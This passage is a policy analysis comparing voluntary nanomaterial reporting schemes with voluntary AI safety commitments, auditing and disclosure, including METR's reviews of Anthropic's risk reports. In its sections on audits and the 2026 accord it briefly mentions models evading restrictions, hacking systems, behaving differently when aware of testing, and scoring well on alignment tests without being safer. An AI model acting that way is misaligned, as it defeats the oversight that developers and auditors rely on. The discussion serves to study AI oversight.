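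None of these measures accounts for quantity. Two of the 29 participants were trade associations for carbon black and synthetic amorphous silica, which industry makes in far greater volumes than carbon nanotubes, so by weight the programme may have covered much more than a tenth of the market. But EPA mainly wanted to learn which materials existed and how they behaved, so the unreported 90 per cent was a serious gap. Weight would be a sensible measure for estimating how many workers handle nanomaterials.

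EPA nevertheless concluded that the programme "can be considered successful". The agency had learned a good deal about which materials companies were making, but the submissions contained little on health or environmental effects. In the same report, EPA said it would consider using its compulsory powers to fill the gaps.

### The British and Australian schemes

The UK scheme did worse. Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted six submissions in the first seven months, four from industry and two from universities. The total reached nine by October 2007 and was still nine in May 2008.

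Defra tried to make reporting easier. According to *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007), the ministry's advisers on hazardous substances reviewed the scheme in the summer of 2007 and concluded that better guidance would raise participation. In 2008 the ministry helped pay for a telephone survey on what companies and researchers were doing with nanomaterials. It also offered advice by phone and visits to anyone who wanted help with a submission, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008).

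The final total was 13, the UK Government (2009) told Parliament. In 2006, 15 companies and trade associations had answered the consultation about the scheme, more than ever supplied data under it. According to Defra's summary, respondents had opposed a minimum production volume for reporting, partly because the government was "unlikely to be overwhelmed by data submissions".

Australia's chemicals regulator made two voluntary calls for information. In 2006, 22 companies reported on 21 types of nanomaterial. When the regulator repeated the exercise for 2008, only seven companies reported, on six materials, even though it also asked for information from research and development this time. Nanowerk's *Limited response to Australian nanomaterials information call* (2010) quotes the regulator's conclusion that the response was limited and similar to those in the United States and Britain. Three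 governments with different forms and definitions all struggled to get companies to report, so it is hard to blame the low response on the design of any one scheme.

### What a company stood to gain and lose

The NMSP offered companies few benefits for joining. EPA offered to name participants on its website and said they might receive feedback on their data. Several commenters had asked EPA to exempt participants from any later reporting rules on nanomaterials, which would have been more valuable. Two wanted firms to be able to file a legally required notification late, without penalty, if they discovered they had missed it. EPA refused to exempt anyone from the chemicals law in return for taking part.

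The costs were easier to see. EPA estimated that a basic submission would take 154 hours of staff time and cost $8,279 per material. That would be a small expense for DuPont, but about 80 per cent of nanotechnology manufacturers had fewer than 20 employees, and a firm that small would have to give up nearly four weeks of one person's work. The in-depth paperwork would take 2,500 hours and cost $130,584 per material, excluding laboratory tests.

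Companies also had reason to worry about attracting the regulator's attention. EPA warned in the launch notice that if a submission showed that a company was making a new chemical without having notified the agency, it would tell the company which legal requirements and enforcement policy applied. A year later, EPA listed among the programme's achievements helping to identify several companies that needed to file notices or inquiries for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). This was a legitimate use of the information, but a cautious lawyer could reasonably have advised a client to wait. Joining could also put a company's name on a public list of nanomaterial producers when campaign groups were calling for strict controls.

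Many respondents to the British consultation also worried that rivals might see commercially sensitive information, and some suggested that a trade association collect the data instead. Defra promised to keep submissions confidential unless their owners agreed otherwise, and to consult the owners if anyone requested the data under freedom of information law. But according to Bergeson, companies told Defra in early 2007 that they were still worried about confidentiality, as well as about the resources that reporting would take and the scheme's uncertain scope.

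The uncertainty about scope was partly deliberate. EPA gave examples of nanoscale materials but declined to set boundaries, so that nobody with useful information would feel excluded. But a firm making a coated powder with particles of many sizes could honestly conclude that it wasn't invited.

The agencies also had trouble finding the companies. Nanotechnology had no industry code of its own in the official US classification, because firms in electronics, medicine, energy and other fields all used it. EPA asked the public how to reach the many small businesses involved, and later used the two product databases to find more companies to approach.

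Some of these obstacles are easier to remove, because an agency can shorten a form, clarify a definition or send someone to help. Defra tried clearer guidance and personal assistance but received only four more submissions between October 2007 and its final count. That suggests confusion was not the main obstacle in Britain. A company that understood the scheme could still decide it had little to gain from joining.

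### Why careless firms have more reason to stay out

The paperwork burden is about the same for firms of a given size, but the risk of disclosure varies. A company with good test results and well-ventilated workshops can show its records to a regulator with little fear, while one whose workers breathe in nanotube dust has much more to lose. Voluntary schemes therefore tend to attract firms with nothing to hide. This self-selection produces the pattern Marchant complains about, in which responsible firms comply while others stay away.

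The effect can be strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that joining brings any firm goodwill worth $20,000, that the paperwork costs $8,000, and that bad news in a submission would lead to restrictions costing $500,000. A careful firm puts the chance of restrictions at 1 per cent, an expected loss of $5,000, so it comes out $7,000 ahead and joins. A careless firm puts the chance at 10 per cent, an expected loss of $50,000, and stays out. Doubling the goodwill to $40,000 would not change either decision.

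Self-selection also distorts what the agency learns. In a hypothetical industry of 600 firms, 300 have good safety controls and 300 have poor ones. If 30 firms with good controls and 6 with poor ones report, the agency would find good controls at 83 per cent of participants, although only 50 per cent of all firms have them. The NMSP was open to this error because one of its purposes was to learn how companies managed risk.

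A company that took part could also be selective, reporting only its safest products. EPA acknowledged that it did not know whether each company had reported everything it made. The Environmental Defense Fund had predicted this problem because EPA had not designed the programme to measure how complete the reports were.

There is little direct evidence that the missing firms were more careless. Many were small, and a lack of staff could explain their absence just as well. A firm that had never tested its product also had less reason to avoid the basic part, which collected only existing data, because it had little to reveal and could join easily. Self-selection in the basic part would therefore mainly have kept out companies that knew or suspected they had a problem. The in-depth part was a greater threat to firms that had never tested their products.

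### Who has signed the AI commitments

Eight companies, including Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI, joined the original seven White House signatories in September 2023. All 12 companies whose safety frameworks METR compared had signed the Seoul commitments.

| Commitment | Companies | Some of those absent |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15 | xAI and all Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments | 16, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
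| Published safety frameworks, December 2025 | 12 | 8 of the Seoul signatories |
| 2026 accord | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon |

These numbers are harder to interpret than the NMSP's, because EPA invited any company that handled nanomaterials. A company missing from a White House ceremony may have refused to sign or may never have been invited. Nobody can calculate a meaningful participation rate for the accord without knowing which companies the government approached.

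Carelessness does not explain every absence. Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the accord, but both signed the two earlier sets of commitments and have published safety frameworks, so they are not averse to safety promises in general. The obvious reason Chinese companies are missing from the 2023 list is that those commitments were an arrangement between companies and the US government. The absence of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI from the Seoul commitments is more significant, because those were open to Chinese developers. Zhipu AI signed at the start, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

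The number of published frameworks is also an imperfect measure of companies' willingness to take part. When METR counted them, European Union rules already required some developers to document how they manage severe risks, and a California law with similar aims took effect in January 2026. Some companies may therefore have written or published their frameworks partly to comply with the law.

### How six signatures can cover most of an industry

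Six developers may represent much more of their industry than EPA's 29 participants did of theirs. Suppose that 20 developers train frontier models, that the six largest each use 15 per cent of the computing power, and that the other 14 share the remaining 10 per cent. If the six largest sign, the participation rate is 30 per cent and coverage is 90 per cent. To reach the same coverage in an industry of 600 equal firms, EPA would have needed 540 participants. These shares are invented, but the real ones are bound to be very uneven because training a frontier model costs so much.

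Each absence also matters more in a concentrated industry. If two of the six largest developers stayed out, coverage in the example would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. Each missing developer would matter as much as 90 missing firms in the industry of 600. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon could therefore be a larger gap than it looks, depending on how much frontier training they do for themselves and, as cloud providers, for others.

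Counting Chinese developers lowers the figure further. Suppose the 20 companies in the example are all outside China, and Chinese developers use half as much computing power as those 20 combined. The total rises from 100 units to 150, and the six signatories' 90 units make up only 60 per cent of it. None of the six companies in the 2026 accord is Chinese, so its coverage looks much better if one counts only American developers.

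Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a deeper problem with measuring coverage by computing power. Users can run such a model on their own machines and retrain it to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model trained with a small share of the world's computing power can therefore reach a great many people, including some whom the developer of a closed model would have blocked.

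How much it matters that some developers stay out depends on the danger. If the concern is that a novice might get help with a biological weapon, the most capable model outside the commitments matters most. One freely available model that could give such help would leave most of the danger in place, even at 90 per cent coverage. Commitments that cover only the companies with the most advanced systems are much more useful if the concern is that a developer might lose control of a new model during training, because those companies are likely to face that problem first.

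Meta, Mistral and Zhipu have all released model weights and signed the Seoul commitments, so open-weight developers can take part. But METR's count of 12 companies with published frameworks did not include Mistral or any of the three Chinese signatories. This suggests that published policies leave out more developers than the commitments do.

### How participation falls as the cost rises

In the NMSP, 29 participants were willing to report what they already knew, and four of them (14 per cent) agreed to help develop new data. EPA took this as a sign that few companies would test their nanomaterials unless they had to. The number of companies that replied fell similarly between Australia's two calls. The second call also asked what health and environmental data companies held, although that may not be why fewer replied.

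The four companies that volunteered for the in-depth part were SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies, and all their materials were carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles. None of the large chemical companies in the basic part joined them, although the American Chemistry Council expressed interest in a research programme. EPA already regarded carbon nanotubes as new chemicals and could require tests before allowing a company to sell them. Nanotube makers may therefore have given up less by volunteering than a company whose product counted as an existing chemical.

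AI companies have dropped out more slowly, at least on paper. Of the 20 Seoul signatories, 12 (60 per cent) had published a framework by December 2025, and six (30 per cent) had stated conditions for halting both development and deployment. Similarly, six of the 11 American signatories signed the 2026 accord, whose commitments go further and include outside audits.

But publishing a framework and writing down the conditions for a halt require very little of a large developer. Both are more like the basic part of the NMSP than like paying for years of toxicity tests. Delaying a valuable model for the sake of safety would be closer to the in-depth part. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses of some kind in the second half of 2026, but two companies out of 20 is a smaller share than EPA managed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other 18, because any maker of a nanomaterial could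 have volunteered it for testing, whereas a developer has no reason to pause until its models come close to a dangerous threshold.

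## Who checks that promises are kept

A company can sign a commitment, publish a framework and then fail to follow it. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, the public learned of it because the company admitted it. Whether the public would learn of a more serious lapse depends on who checks the company and on what terms.

### Four levels of verification

In a self-assessment, the company checks itself. In a review by a chosen partner, it invites an outside group and they agree the terms together. An accredited auditor is also an outsider, but works to a standard that somebody else wrote, and a separate body has confirmed that the auditor is competent and impartial. Government inspectors can demand records and entry even if the company objects.

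| Level | Who pays | Who sets the standard | What access the checker has | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The company | The company, or whoever drafted the code | Anything managers allow | Anyone the company chooses to tell |
| Review by a chosen partner | The company or the partner's donors | The company and the partner | Whatever the two agree | The company first, then often the public |
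| Audit by an accredited third party | The company | A standards body | Whatever the standard requires, within an agreed scope | The company; the public may learn only that it passed |
| Government inspection | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The law | Whatever the law compels | The regulator, and the courts in a dispute |

The levels differ in how much control the company gives up, and they don't reliably indicate how skilled the checker is. A partner that employs AI researchers may notice things that an inspector with a checklist would miss, but the company can decide not to invite the partner back.

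An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, because the company can hire someone else next year. Accreditation partly offsets this, since an auditor that passes everyone may lose its accreditation.

### How the nanotechnology codes handled checking

The European Commission's project on its research code produced the CodeMeter, a self-assessment tool that laboratories could use to compare their practices with the code's principles. No outsider had to confirm the answers. The Commission had already found those principles too general to implement easily, so even a scrupulous laboratory would have struggled to tell a good answer from a bad one. A self-assessment can still help people who want to comply, for instance by reminding them to consider how they dispose of leftover particles, but it gives others little reason to trust the result.

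The NMSP was self-assessment too, even though a government ran it, because companies described their own materials and precautions.

CENARIOS (Certifiable Nanospecific Risk Management and Monitoring System) went further than either. A company that adopted it set up procedures for assessing the risks of its nanomaterials and tracking new findings about them. TÜV SÜD, a large German testing and certification company, then certified those procedures. This was close to a third-party audit, but the scheme showed no visible development after 2008.

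One likely reason is that a certificate is worth its price only if somebody rewards the holder. Chemical companies accept outside monitoring under Responsible Care partly because their trade association requires it, but nanotube makers faced no such requirement. Some insurers required nanotechnology firms to manage their risks, but firms could do that without buying this certificate. Firms also could not expect a private certificate to exempt them from later rules, since EPA had refused such exemptions even to NMSP participants.

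The certificate also gave buyers less information than they wanted. Because there were few exposure limits and test methods were unsettled, an auditor could confirm that a firm had a procedure for assessing risk, but not that its particles were safe to breathe. Buyers therefore could not have used the certificate to tell which of two suppliers had the safer product.

Cost probably deterred others, since many nanotechnology firms were tiny and could download the Nano Risk Framework for free. The recession that stopped work on the Responsible NanoCode probably discouraged firms too. These explanations are based on the state of the industry at the time, not on firms' own accounts of why they stayed away, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

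### Scoring companies from the public record

Outsiders can do some checking without being invited. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined a year later. The commitments came with no standard for judging compliance, so the researchers broke the eight commitments down into a detailed rubric and awarded marks for conduct that the companies had publicly disclosed.

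On average, the companies earned just over half of the available marks. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protections a company had promised. The company may still be guarding its weights, since it has good reasons not to publish details of its security. The study therefore measures openness better than conduct. Nobody can confirm a promise about weight security from a company's website, so someone has to inspect the protections from inside the company.

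### The terms of the 2026 accord

The 2026 accord provides for someone to do so. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes from the document, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company commits to:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what the developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
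2. Give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal and external checkers, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

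The first two layers are self-assessment, and so is the fourth, since directors belong to the company even when they are independent of its managers. The third could be a review by a chosen partner or an accredited audit, because the phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both.

An internal team is only useful if managers listen to it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before one of the models breached Hugging Face. The board committee is presumably meant to catch such cases, and it would be more likely to do so if staff and outside evaluators could contact it directly.

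The wording of the third layer limits what an audit can find. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer plans to have software review 1 per cent of its models' sessions for signs of trouble. If the software does review 1 per cent, the auditor can report that the control works. The accord does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether 1 per cent is enough.

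The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, so Trump's phrase "morally binding" is accurate. According to Duball, he also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. That is a fair argument against sending in inspectors who lack the expertise, but a weaker one against outside checks in general, and it is hard to reconcile with the accord's own requirement for such checks.

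The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December 2026, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on five dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House statement.

| What each company should have done | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
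| Engaged an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announced a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convened its independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

(The December statement names SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, where the accord had his AI company, xAI.)

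The dates make the accord easier to check. In January 2027 a journalist can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. But the deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to test. The board committee is due to meet at the end of that same month, so it may well review compliance before an audit report exists. The committee's date is also less firm than the others, since the White House said only that each company "will aim to have" the meeting by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. And as Stan points out, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

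If a company misses a deadline, the task force can complain but has no power to punish it. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

### Who audits the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the serious risks. Customers could then mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

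Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from rules requiring accreditation. This is a reason to be wary of the remedy, but not of the objection, which anyone can check against the accord's wording. Desai also concedes that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers, and that neither technical evaluators nor traditional assurance firms have all the necessary skills. An evaluator may understand how a model behaves under attack but know little about testing a company's internal controls, while an accountant may have the opposite problem.

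Eleven days before the accord, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, proposed their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked every frontier developer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. They said an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on its findings. It should also have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees and be able to speak directly to the board. They also asked for several evaluators in each company, with freedom to publish their disagreements, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

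Many of the signatories work for organisations that evaluate models, so they too have an interest in the outcome. Their conditions would still exclude some likely candidates. A consultancy that earns most of its money helping businesses adopt AI would find it harder than a nonprofit to avoid other dealings with a developer. The letter describes its list as incomplete and cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write such terms.

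California passed laws in 2026 on certifying AI auditors, which begins to fill a gap in the accord. Public certification stops a company and its auditor from deciding between themselves what counts as qualified, but the accord does not require signatories to choose a certified auditor. Certification also leaves open what auditors should check for, a problem CENARIOS had even though TÜV SÜD's credentials were not in doubt.

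None of these arrangements amounts to government inspection. A voluntary federal framework for frontier models followed a White House meeting in August 2026, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that its rulebook is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what standard it applies. Three bills in Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations, so the quality of private auditors would matter even more.

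### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest record of outside checking in AI so far comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR is a chosen partner, and the terms of its reviews have varied considerably. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and other material, and its staff answered questions.

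A later review had a much narrower basis. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR reviewed the section on misalignment, which is the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for low risk on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The section also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is close to pure self-assessment.

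METR assessed whether the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was as low as Anthropic claimed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

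Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

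Jurkovic and colleagues in effect accepted something like the first of Anthropic's eight claims and doubted much of the rest, which is much less reassuring than "METR agrees that the risk is low". Their agreement also will not last long, because it rests on limited capability, the one protection that each new model is designed to remove. A pass or fail certificate would have hidden all of this, because Anthropic and a company with excellent safeguards would both have passed.

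Anthropic has since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, it announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. METR's team had begun its October review under the old arrangement. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate.

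METR had wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which drew on extensive non-public data about another section of the August report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but the wider access also let it question whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic used that right heavily, but METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made.

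A reviewer chosen by the company can still criticise it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access, although it could have stopped asking for reviews. That reflects well on both organisations, but the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August report. The record of one developer that volunteered also does not show how the other five signatories will treat their auditors.

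### Whether it is too early to audit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants more outside scrutiny but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. A financial auditor, for example, can count the stock in a warehouse and compare the total with the accounts. AI companies do not usually make safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests.

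Rare behaviour is especially hard to audit. Suppose a model tries to get round its restrictions once in every 10,000 sessions. An auditor who reads 1,000 sessions at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Both figures hold only if the auditor recognises the behaviour and the model acts the same way when tested. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own assessment is that its models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

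An auditor who cannot measure a risk will tend to check procedures instead, such as whether a policy exists, whether the right people signed it and whether the meetings took place. CENARIOS auditors, for example, could certify a firm's procedures when nobody knew which exposures were dangerous. In AI, an early certificate might do more harm than none if it reassured customers and legislators about risks that no one had measured.

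The reply is that audit standards develop only through use. Desai notes that the assurance profession spent decades working out its rules on competence and independence for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Nobody could have written them in full before the first audit. Audit standards for AI are starting to develop this way on a small scale. A new service from an accountants' association and a company that insures AI combines a conventional examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the research threshold also exposed an ambiguity that might have gone unnoticed if no outsider had tried to apply the rule to real figures.

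Nanotechnology offers some support for this view too. The Nano Risk Framework, which DuPont tried out on its own materials, grew into an international standard, while CENARIOS, for which there was little sign of demand, did not develop further. But practice improved the paperwork more than the science. The exposure limits that an employer could measure against came from NIOSH, not from auditing.

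The two arguments apply to different promises. An auditor could check today whether a developer keeps the logs it says it keeps, who can copy its model weights, whether it ran the tests in its framework and whether anyone acted on the results. Security auditors already examine similar things in other industries, so waiting for a better science of alignment would be a poor reason to leave these promises unchecked. Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence for weight security.

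Whether a model is safe to release is still a matter of expert judgement, and Cotra's warning matters more here. METR's October review is a better pattern for that judgement than a certificate, because METR gave its best guess and the reasons to doubt it. The accord allows either. A company that prefers a certificate can satisfy the third layer by hiring a firm to confirm that its controls work as designed.

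## What is disclosed, and to whom

METR could question Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because it had read the internal version, which the public has never seen. A voluntary programme may pass information to a government, an outside reviewer or the public, and one of these audiences may be well informed while the others learn very little. A government can use the information to write rules. A reviewer can test the company's reasoning but usually has no power to act on what it finds. The public includes scientists, journalists and customers who might notice what the other two missed.

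### What companies told EPA

Most NMSP submissions described a material's physical and chemical properties, its actual or planned uses, the basic manufacturing process and the company's precautions. EPA concluded in January 2009 that the submissions had considerably improved its understanding of which nanoscale materials were in commerce. It learned, for example, that companies made many of the materials only for research and development, which gave it early notice of products that might reach the market later. It also identified 18 materials that might count as new chemicals under US law. EPA believed it would not otherwise have obtained this information in less than a year.

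The submissions contained much less about danger. To assess a risk, a regulator needs to know how harmful a material is and how much of it reaches people or the environment. EPA had listed hazard and exposure among the main kinds of data it wanted, but a number of submissions lacked them. Very few included a study of toxicity or of environmental fate, meaning where a material goes and what it turns into after release. Some companies did not fully identify the material. They might mention a coating without naming it, or leave out the crystal structure, so EPA could not always tell which chemical it was.

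EPA reviewed each submission much as it would review a new chemical, and had not yet found any that called for action to prevent an unreasonable risk. However, it had so few toxicity studies to read that it was unlikely to find many.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) considered this result inadequate. In a press release, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009), it said that at most a few per cent of the materials had toxicity or fate data. It added that the submissions covered only one in seven of the chemical structures behind the nanomaterials in use or development, and that companies had kept much of the content secret. Richard Denison, an EDF scientist who had sat on EPA's advisory committee, said the agency had "squandered precious time".

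EPA and EDF reached opposite conclusions about the programme from much the same evidence. EPA compared what it knew with what it had known a year earlier, while EDF asked whether anyone could now tell which materials were safe. EPA had set up the programme to give regulation a firmer scientific basis, and by that standard EDF's question is more important.

EPA could read the confidential parts of the submissions and still found very few toxicity studies, so secrecy does not explain the shortage. Some companies may have kept unfavourable results to themselves, but EDF took the shortage as confirmation that scientists had adequately studied only a small fraction of nanomaterials. EPA's legal powers were a poor remedy. According to *Out of Hibernation*, the Center for Progressive Reform's commentary on the interim report, EPA could demand existing data on a chemical's effects, but to order new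 tests it first had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without data on hazards.

### The trade-off between confidentiality and participation

Many companies claimed part of their submissions as confidential business information, which a regulator receives on condition that it is not made public. EPA posted the non-confidential submissions on its website. For confidential ones, it posted a copy with the secrets removed, but only if the company supplied one. Two companies on EDF's list of participants kept even their names secret.

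EPA had learned from other countries' voluntary schemes that such schemes needed confidentiality to succeed. A firm that has spent years developing a coating to stop its particles from clumping might describe it to EPA if rivals cannot read the description. But then a toxicologist who has found a similar coating harmful cannot know what the firm is using, and so cannot warn anyone. Outsiders also cannot tell a thorough submission from a thin one, so a firm that spends weeks on its paperwork gets no more public credit than one that sends in a page.

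EPA and Defra both offered confidentiality, but few companies participated in either scheme, so confidentiality was not enough by itself. Neither agency tried full publication, so nobody knows how many of the NMSP's 29 participants would have stayed away without confidentiality.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models that include safety test results. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports.

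The evidence behind the conclusions is often private. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of models' research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. Readers of the report got a summary of the results.

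A summary can be true and still give the wrong impression. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Readers needed to know about that uncertainty because a doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's own policy. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

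### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is a good test of how much a reviewer with wide access can disclose. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

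Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for different kinds of training, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also received forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

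Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team's evidence included an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
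| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

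Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

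The published analyses of the index give estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Its judgement of "around twice" therefore rests partly on evidence that readers have to take on trust, and METR acknowledged that they were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further. By Mowshowitz's account, METR saw no such bottleneck. Outsiders cannot check this finding, which may be the assessment's most important one about the future.

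METR has seen far more than Britain's Parliament has. On 27 November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a company with grounds for not publishing material can still show it to a committee in confidence. Mowshowitz has urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

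### The unpublished review framework of August 2026

METR's readers at least know what question it set out to answer, but the public could not see the rules of the US government's review framework.

On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to design, within 60 days, a way to review frontier models before release. Developers could voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days. Officials discussed the draft framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

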